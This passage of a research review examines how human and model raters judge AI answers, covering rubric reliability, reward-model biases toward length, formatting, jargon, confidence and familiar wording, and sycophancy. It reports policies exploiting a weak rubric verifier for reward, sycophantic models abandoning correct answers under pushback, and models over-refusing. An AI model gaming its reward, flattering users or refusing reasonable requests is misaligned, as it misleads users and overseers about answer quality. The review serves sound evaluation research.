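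The narrower questions probably also helped. Belli and colleagues say that the flow made clinicians more consistent with each other, but give no figures from before the change. Having fewer possible answers is not enough by itself to improve agreement. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion and 38–58% of the time on four graded ones. With correction for chance and credit for near misses, however, agreement was highest on naturalness, one of the graded criteria.

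VERA-MH also settles in advance some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. One dimension is whether the chatbot reminds users of the limits of AI, so a clinician who thinks such reminders are pointless should still mark a missing one as a fault. The agreement of 0.77 shows that trained clinicians can apply this standard consistently, but not that they would all have chosen it. Isolating the effect of the rubric would require the same clinicians to judge the same conversations with both rubrics.

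### Yes-or-no questions for physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether responses met criteria drawn from a set of 34. Usually two physicians judged the same criterion for the same response. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, but they marked 77.0% of criteria as met, so someone who always answered "met" would match a physician 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random in these proportions would agree in about 65% of cases, so the observed agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. This is higher than the psychiatrists' coefficients and much lower than VERA-MH's. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% on how responses expressed uncertainty to 30.0% on whether they asked for missing context, and was 25.8% on emergency referrals.

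HealthBench uses macro-F1 to avoid rewarding a grader who always says "met". *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", each of which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A grader who always says "met" would get 0.87 on "met", 0 on "not met" and 0.44 overall. At the reported rates, two physicians would score about 0.68 against each other.

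Language models can give consistent scores with a rubric and still disagree with experts. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had four recent models score 18 simulated Japanese counseling sessions three times each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the criterion. All four models rated overall quality 1.17 to 1.93 points higher on a five-point scale than a panel of 15 counseling experts did.

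### Good criteria and bad ones

Two raters can agree on whether a response meets a criterion even if that criterion has little to do with what the user needs. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the criteria matter, using 1,147 pairs of responses they had selected for difficulty. In many pairs, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Two experts worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on and removed subjective ones.

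Two people then judged a random sample of 100 pairs. They picked the response that the dataset labeled as better 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics generated by Gemini. With only 100 pairs, 61.0% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The people did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so the test does not show whether the generated rubrics slightly improved their accuracy or reduced it. Gemini was somewhat less accurate than the people, at 83.0% with the human-written rubrics and 54.0% with the generated ones.

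In one example, a user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% and calculated a sum scored higher than one that asked for the rate. Generated rubrics did especially badly on safety prompts, where they often rewarded compliance with requests that the model should have refused.

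Across five ways of generating rubrics, 26% to 54% of the human-written criteria had a match in the generated list, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Some of these unmatched criteria may have been good, because the experts had deliberately kept their lists short and the model that did the matching agreed with people in only 79% of a sample. But generating more rubrics for each prompt did not raise the judges' accuracy much, whereas adding more human criteria did. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt to 85.3% with eight.

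### What a weighted sum can distort

Adding up scores on good criteria can still produce a bad total, because the total depends on the weights. In the blue sky rubric, raising the weight for simple words from 3 to 6 gives the vague response C a reward of 0.61 and the correct but technical response B a reward of 0.56. A developer might consider either weight reasonable, but training would favor B with a weight of 3 and C with a weight of 6.

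Adding up the scores also lets a response make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting minor ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a prompt whose rubric required the response to name a real National Football League quarterback. Neither response did, and the judging model chose the one that met four of the five criteria. If a requirement is essential, the developer should make failure on it decisive, as VERA-MH does with serious harm.

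Overlapping criteria count the same quality twice. The psychiatrists scored severity and likelihood of harm separately, but the scores had a correlation of 0.914, perhaps because an overall impression influenced both. A reward that weighted all eight factors equally would give a quarter of its points to what was nearly a single judgment. The correlation between empathy and boundaries varied much more between psychiatrists (0.05, 0.40 and 0.90), so those criteria would overlap heavily for one rater and hardly at all for another.

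A missing criterion is the hardest rubric problem to spot. Rubric authors can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that required the judge to verify correctness, or the response to leave something out, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

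### Higher scores, worse answers

Training on a rubric can lead a model to exploit any of these gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. One language model, called the verifier, decided which criteria each response met, and those decisions determined the reward. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

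With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward rose steeply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. In a preliminary check on science questions, this older model wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of all its judgments and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%, measured against the panel's majority vote. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

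The verifier often gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, for a claim the response had only implied, or for covering the right topic without making the required point. A stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistakes but about a seventh as many. The share of new credit that the whole panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The stronger verifier did not solve the problem of missing criteria. After medical training with this verifier, panel models using the rubric chose the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same models chose the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

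Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows for penalties, but every weight in their training data was positive, so the policy lost points for adding a false or irrelevant sentence only if a criterion covered it. This is a plausible cause of the decline, but they did not test it by retraining with negative criteria. They also ran each setup only once. All the judges were models, so the experiment does not show directly that people would prefer the original answers. HealthBench provides a partial check because its criteria come from physicians. The policy trained with the weaker verifier reached its best HealthBench score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward was still rising.

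## Experiments that change the response: confidence, style and flattery

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and change one feature of the response, such as how confident it sounds, while leaving the rest alone as far as they can. If raters then judge the two versions differently, the altered feature caused the difference. Recorded choices alone cannot show that a feature caused a preference. Longer answers, for example, may win more often because they contain more useful information.

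These experiments can mislead if the alteration changes more than the trait being tested. In the blue sky example, response D claims that the sky reflects the sea. A researcher could add "It is well established that" before this claim, and any change in raters' judgments would be an effect of tone. But a language model rewriting the answer to sound hesitant might add that the sea may not be the real reason. That version would be more accurate as well as less confident, so raters could prefer it for either reason.

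### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the confidence and complexity of responses from five models that are now outdated. They requested news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added an extra instruction to most of the requests. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two others were to use simple words and to use technical language. The crowdworkers who judged the outputs never saw these instructions.

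One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, a second marked specific types of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. Because the instructions could also change how many errors the outputs actually contained, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own judgments as the expert standard.

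| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in assertive outputs as in hesitant ones, while the crowdworkers found less than a third as many. Crowdworkers also missed more inconsistencies with the request when the output was assertive. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors they marked, but it seems to have made repetition harder for them to notice. They marked repetition in 3.2% of complex outputs, while the researchers marked it in 15.2%.

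The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. In an earlier part of the study, they agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.64, but raters can also agree because they overlook the same error.

The size of the effect is uncertain. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five settings, each of the researchers' percentages comes from about 60 outputs, and the 24.6% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers also knew what they expected to find and could recognize assertive outputs, so they may have examined those more closely. They acknowledge that their judgments were not strictly unbiased.

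The instructions changed more than tone. Hesitant models refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an extra instruction. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, but the remaining hesitant outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one hesitant model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Errors in the assertive outputs may therefore have been harder to find for reasons other than tone. A better-controlled experiment would put the same false claims into the assertive and hesitant versions.

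### Hedged answers

Crowdworkers gave the hesitant outputs the lowest quality scores, but this doesn't show that people dislike honest uncertainty. The models were following an instruction to be "defensive" and to seem unfamiliar with the topic, which is much more than adding "probably" to a doubtful claim.

Newer evidence on hedging is limited and mixed. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how AI agents can remember users' preferences, summarizes two studies of language models' answers. In one, impersonal hedges did not significantly affect people's ratings, and the answers seemed equally honest and competent with or without them. In the other, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave people advice from a GPT model during a word game. People were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained hedges or boosters (words that express extra confidence).

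Raters who prefer answers without hedges choose the less accurate answer when the evidence is uncertain, because the hedge is then part of the correct answer. When the facts are well established, this preference is harmless, since a hedge would only make the answer vaguer.

### How a bad impression spreads

Hosking and colleagues' earlier experiment tested whether raters can judge one quality independently of another. Crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and a separate group scored overall quality. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced a response with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Workers scored the substituted answer lower than the other response in the pair over 97% of the time.

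A misplaced answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false or to contradict itself, yet crowdworkers marked misplaced answers as false and self-contradictory more often. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of unrelated qualities. Workers did not mark the misplaced answers down for repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easier to check, so the overall impression may matter most where checking takes effort.

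Part of the effect on factual accuracy could instead come from raters checking facts against the request. If a request asks about a toaster and the answer describes a kettle, a rater may call the description false because it is false of the toaster. Raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request, but some may not have followed that instruction. This explanation works less well for self-contradiction, which raters can judge from the answer alone.

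Halo effects weaken the case for rubrics, because a rater's separate scores may partly reflect one general impression, as the psychiatrists' two harm scores may have done. Asking for specific judgments also affects the overall score. Workers who had checked outputs against a list of error types gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores of workers who had not seen the list.

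Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request lowered it much less. They conclude that a single score under-represents accuracy.

This result may have occurred because raters forgive factual errors in otherwise good answers or because they don't notice them. The estimate relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, and the later experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. Many answers counted as accurate therefore probably contained errors, which would make accuracy seem less important than it was to raters who noticed them. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores gets only a weak signal about truth.

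### Padding, lists, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) altered five features of responses and compared people's choices with those of trained models. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Each was tested with 100 queries, and those for agreement expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

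GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to add more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and discarded the original answer. Rewriting can improve the wording or introduce mistakes, so comparing a rewrite with the original would mix these side effects with the effect of the feature. Comparing two rewrites should partly cancel the side effects.

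Three people recruited through Prolific judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided the result. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs instead, because many of those queries required knowledge of language technology. The team tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

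| Added feature | People preferred the altered version | Reward models preferred it | Reward models contradicted the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Not stated exactly |
| Structure | About 90% | 89.5% | About 13% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Agreement and flattery | About 50% | Slightly less than people | About 41% |
| Vagueness | Far less than the models | About 61% | Over 50% |

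When a rewrite added little besides padding or jargon, people usually preferred the version without it. The reward models favored the longer version and showed almost no preference for or against jargon. Given how often people and the models each chose the version with jargon, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs if their choices were unrelated. They disagreed slightly more often than that, so the models' choices on jargon showed no sign of reflecting people's reasons.

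The language models acting as judges chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models' choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness.

The reward models may have learned these preferences from their training data. In 2,500 pairs from these data, when only one response contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the experiment. Technical terms may often come with expert content in ordinary data, so a model can learn to reward the terms themselves. When the experiment separated the terms from the content, people no longer preferred jargon.

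With about 100 pairs per feature, the human percentages have margins of error of up to 10 points. Raters were also deeply divided on some features. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three raters voting at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75% on average. The raters scored 74.1% on flattery, so the "majority" was often close to random, and even an excellent reward model would often have differed from it. Votes on length were just as divided (71.9%), but the overall preference for the shorter version is too large to be explained by chance.

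The rewrites did not always isolate the feature. In the paper's example of added length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise also gains new information, the advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. In the appendix, the instruction for removing structure repeats the one for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs did not test what the paper says they did. The people who supplied the human standard for vagueness had already defined it as a flaw.

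### Answers that take the user's side

Flattery is hard to isolate because agreeing with someone changes the content of an answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the verdict but kept the style the same. They chose four disputes in which GPT-4o had sided with the person telling the story but Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote its answers to reach the opposite verdict.

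The 804 participants each read one dispute and one answer while imagining themselves as the storyteller. They rated supportive answers about 9% higher in quality, although those answers contradicted the Reddit users' consensus. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and the supportive version again scored about 9% higher. But the comparison chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so this gap may reflect dislike of the condemnation more than a preference for support.

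Including a neutral chatbot helps separate these explanations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one challenged the user. All three had the same instructions on tone and format. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of people chose the affirming one, well above the third expected by chance. Affirmation attracted people even when they could avoid criticism by choosing the neutral chatbot.

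Stronger flattery does not seem to improve ratings further. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people scripted conflicts with replies at five levels of validation, from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or mildly supportive replies, then fell with flattering ones. Perceived warmth also usually peaked at mild support, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again at the most effusive level.

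Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit in live conversations. They assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other.

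| Measure | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after a simulated user pushed back | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Agreement with users' stated views on one test | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Participants' ratings of respect and satisfaction | Lower than all other versions | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions | No significant difference from the ordinary model |

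On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model on respect and 0.52 points lower on trust. They did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the accuracy figures come from separate automatic tests. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so Naveed and Fain cannot say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it.

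*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) independently varied how readily an agent adopted the user's view and how complimentary it was. In their comments, some participants said they appreciated agents that acknowledged their views. Others became suspicious of agents that always agreed, and ten criticized the quality of those agents' arguments.

The experiments suggest that people like answers that side with them and react badly to answers that fault them, while lavish praise helps little and can backfire. Agreeableness is still a problem for training, because the ordinary model in Naveed and Fain's study was already agreeable enough to give up many correct answers under pressure, and its users saw nothing wrong with it.

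The effect may also depend on whose opinion the answer supports. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged replies to model-written opinions and were evenly split on flattery. Hired raters who judge other people's prompts might therefore reward flattery less than users who rate replies to their own messages. This is only a hypothesis, because Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred supportive answers even when they just imagined the dispute was theirs.

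### When is a preference a bias?

People chose the more structured answer in about 90% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. Headings and lists help readers find what they need, so this preference can be reasonable when the developer asks which answer a user would rather receive. It is a bias when the developer asks which answer is more accurate, because formatting does not affect accuracy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this question by treating people's choices as the target. Their ideal reward model would prefer each feature exactly as often as people do. By that standard, the reward models were well calibrated on structure. But the standard cannot reveal a bias that people and models share. If the Prolific raters mistakenly judged a list more reliable than a paragraph, a reward model that copied their mistake would still count as well calibrated.

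Using people's choices as the standard also protects their legitimate tastes. To correct the reward models, the researchers trained them on new pairs in which the rejected response had extra jargon, length or structure. Conflicts with people's choices fell by 17 percentage points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, which people liked. That rise could be due to chance, but it illustrates the risk of treating every surface feature as a fault.

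A better test would vary both formatting and accuracy. Raters would choose between a correct answer and a false one, with headings on the correct answer, the false answer, or neither. Headings do little harm if they only affect choices between equally accurate answers, but if they lead raters to choose false answers over correct ones, they are a source of bias even if every rater sincerely likes them.

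If the majority of three raters prefers the structured response in 90% of pairs, and every pair splits raters in the same proportion, then about 80% of individual judgments favor structure. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of 1.4 points. Suppose raters also choose a correct answer over a false one 80% of the time when both are plain. If the two effects add up, a well-structured false answer will tie with a plain correct one. Nobody has shown that they do add up, and raters may care less about structure once they notice an error. However, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers usually did not notice errors.

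Flattery can be judged in the same way. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people said that an affirming chatbot gave them more emotional support than a neutral one, but not significantly more useful information. Those who chose it over the alternatives said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They knew what they were getting, so this looks like a taste rather than a bias. Cheng and colleagues' participants praised the supportive chatbot's objectivity about as often as the critical one's. Their higher ratings for the supportive chatbot were biased if they gave them because they mistook support for an impartial verdict.

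Even an informed preference can have drawbacks that a rating at the end of a conversation doesn't capture. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal matters with an assigned chatbot for three weeks. Users of the affirming version found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version, but reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

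## What large sets of recorded choices show about length, agreement and familiarity

Experiments on rewritten answers can show that padding or flattery changes people's choices, but not how much such features matter among the answers raters normally see. Datasets of past choices contain many thousands of these ordinary answers, but their features rarely vary one at a time. A longer answer may also be more complete, better formatted or written by a better model, so researchers use regression to try to separate these influences.

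### How a regression separates two features

Logistic regression uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, but builds the gap between two responses' scores from their features:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\left(\alpha_1\phi_1+\alpha_2\phi_2+\dots\right)$$

In the simplest version, φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Fitting the model finds the coefficients α that make the recorded choices most probable. With a coefficient of 0.3 for length, the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 57% of the time. If other features already give the longer answer an 88% chance of winning, the same coefficient raises it only to 91%.

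Suppose raters behave exactly like this, with a coefficient of 0.3 for being longer and 1 for being correct, and correct answers in the dataset tend to be long:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer answer is correct | 40 | 79% |
| Both are equally correct | 50 | 57% |
| Only the shorter answer is correct | 10 | 33% |

Across all 100 pairs, the longer answer wins about 63% of the time. An analyst who recorded only length would estimate a coefficient of 0.55, nearly twice the true value. Recording correctness as well would bring the estimate down to 0.3. Collecting more pairs without recording correctness would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

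### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied this method to 15,000 of Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness comparisons. They used Anthropic's Claude 2 to generate features that might matter, then merged similar ones into a list of 24, including truthfulness, relevance, politeness and humour. For each pair, they used GPT-4 to label which response had more of each feature or whether the two were similar.

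The researchers fitted a Bayesian version of the regression, which assumes that every coefficient is probably close to zero, so a feature gets a large one only if the data clearly support it. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set, while a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data predicted about 72%. Based on the agreement rate for these data, the most any such predictor could achieve is roughly 63% to 75%. The 24 labels therefore seem to capture most of what could be predicted.

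Even the largest effects shifted a response's chance of winning from 50% by about 6 percentage points (a coefficient of about 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of a win. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. To check whether the ranking of features was stable, Sharma and colleagues refitted the model on six versions of the data, each omitting a different sixth of the pairs, and again with individual features removed. Agreement with the user stayed near the top throughout, but an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions.

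Agreement ranks high partly because the researchers combined two features. GPT-4 had labeled agreement with views the user stated separately from agreement with views the user implied. The researchers could not separate the two estimated effects well enough to report each one, so they reported a combined effect and ranked it against the effects of single features.

The label also covers more than flattery. GPT-4 was asked which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user mentions being vegetarian, a vegetarian recipe matches their preferences better than a beef stew, and a rater who chooses it is rewarding helpfulness. The regression included relevance as a separate feature, which may have accounted for some of these cases but probably not all.

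Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages, so the beliefs expressed in them were usually their own. Sharma and colleagues also tested crowdworkers who had no such stake. These workers compared pairs of replies to 266 common misconceptions, in which one reply explained the user's mistake and the other agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably for the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise. Outside raters therefore have one less reason to reward agreement, but a false argument can still convince them.

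For 95% of the misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction. The correction gave no explanation, so the higher score may reflect detail as much as agreement. When the truthful reply included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

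### Length and formatting in Arena votes

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors' votes produce a ranking of models. The standard calculation is a Bradley-Terry regression with one coefficient for each model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site added coefficients for four features of the answers: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature it used the relative difference

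$$z=\frac{\text{amount in A}-\text{amount in B}}{\text{amount in A}+\text{amount in B}}$$

and then normalised the result. Length is counted in tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. Before normalising, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

The length coefficient depends on whether a model does better against the same opponent when its answer is relatively long. Because every model has its own coefficient, the length coefficient does not simply reflect a tendency of better models to write more.

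| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as seems likely, an answer whose relative length is one standard deviation greater wins about 56% of otherwise even votes. Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so when length is left out, the coefficient for lists includes much of the effect of length.

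The adjustment separated models that had looked equal. In August 2024 these five shared sixth place:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

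A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th, even though length had by far the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both how unusual its style is and how much voters like that style. Many models also had nearly equal scores, so a modest change in score could move a model several places.

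Adjusting a ranking for style does not always make it fairer. If a model's long answers win because they contain more useful information, the adjustment attributes part of their quality to style. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning problems, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

Refusals also link length to winning, because they are usually short. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article on the same ranking, describes GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. If full answers beat refusals 90% of the time and length had no other effect, refusals in 5% of the pairs would give longer answers 52% of all votes. Refusals could therefore explain some of the apparent preference for longer answers, but they would have to be far more common to explain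 all of it.

In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and Li extended the adjustment to the number of emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They warn that positive answers may also be better, the same problem as with length.

### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these tendencies affect raters of model outputs. To measure how familiar a response was, they used base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained on human preferences. A base model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. The average logarithm of these probabilities is higher for conventional wording than for unusual wording.

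To hold quality constant, the researchers used the first HelpSteer dataset, in which raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more familiar response was rated more helpful. The coefficient was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the measure of familiarity, and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, a base model from another developer. Both standard errors were about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

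A response that was more familiar by one standard deviation won about 59% of otherwise even choices. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in familiarity to one above it raised the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the regression used all 28,283 pairs and included the difference in correctness, the coefficients fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49. But the same two-standard-deviation change raised the chance of winning by 28 or 29 points, because familiarity differed more among these pairs.

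These effects are large compared with those for agreement or length, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and a rater asked about helpfulness should reward all three. Garbled or clumsy wording is also improbable, so part of the preference for familiar text may be a reasonable preference for good writing. The reported regressions adjust only for correctness. Adding HelpSteer's verbosity ratings would show whether familiarity is partly a proxy for length.

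A broader check covered four more datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred response was the more familiar one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The paper describes this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but some figures in its chart are less than 4 points above, and the lowest, 51.6%, is within the margin of error of 50%. The check did not hold correctness constant, and GPT-4, not people, labeled one of the four datasets.

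Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters' preference for conventional responses makes trained models repeat a few stereotyped answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that raters have this preference, but reports that models do not always lose variety as a result. Depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can be more varied than the texts they are supposed to match.

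### What recorded choices cannot settle

Adjusting for more features does not always make an estimate more accurate, because it can change what is being estimated. In the blue sky example, adding a sentence about scattered light makes an answer both longer and more informative. A regression that adjusts for informativeness estimates how much raters like extra words that add no information. Without that adjustment, it estimates how much they like longer answers as they normally occur. A developer who wants to remove padding needs the first estimate, but could easily mistake the second for it.

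Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause a preference. A feature that only accompanies quality can predict the recorded choices as well as one that contributes to quality. Randomised trials could separate the two, and LMSYS planned to run some.

Features can also be correlated. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that a language model classified as endorsing the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the responding model and the prompt. If raters like longer answers, a regression that omits length would underestimate how much they like agreement. Sharma and colleagues' 24 features included conciseness but not raw length. The link between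 length and agreement may have been weaker or reversed in their older data.

The result also depended on how the researchers defined agreement. When they used each model's separate yes-or-no verdict on the dispute instead of the judge's reading of the response, the difference in length shrank to 15 characters and was no longer reliable.

Token counts are exact, but a language model can be wrong about which response is "more truthful." If a feature's true coefficient is 0.3 and the model gets the direction wrong at random in 20% of pairs, the estimated coefficient falls to about 0.18. Systematic errors are worse. If the model mistakes confident answers for truthful ones, as people sometimes do, the coefficient for truthfulness will include some of the reward for confidence. Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2. This makes random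 errors less of a concern but does not rule out a mistake that both models share.

### Why findings about length differ

The average effect of length on people's choices differs between studies, even in direction. Arena's voters favoured longer answers, and *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, found that people slightly favoured them too. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model pad its answers, people usually chose the shorter version.

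The longer answers in these studies were longer for different reasons, so the results conflict less than they seem to. On Arena, two models answer independently, and the longer answer may include a step or an example that the other lacks. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to add length without adding content. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) raises the same issue for AI judges. When one of two answers from the same model was much longer, GPT-4 almost always preferred it, but the paper notes that the longer answers could have been better.

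In *PARIKSHA*, the preference for longer answers grew with the difference in length but weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because models were weaker in some languages. In one recent analysis of PRISM, the median response had only 57 words. Thirty more words might supply a missing reason in a response that short but would hardly change a 500-word one.

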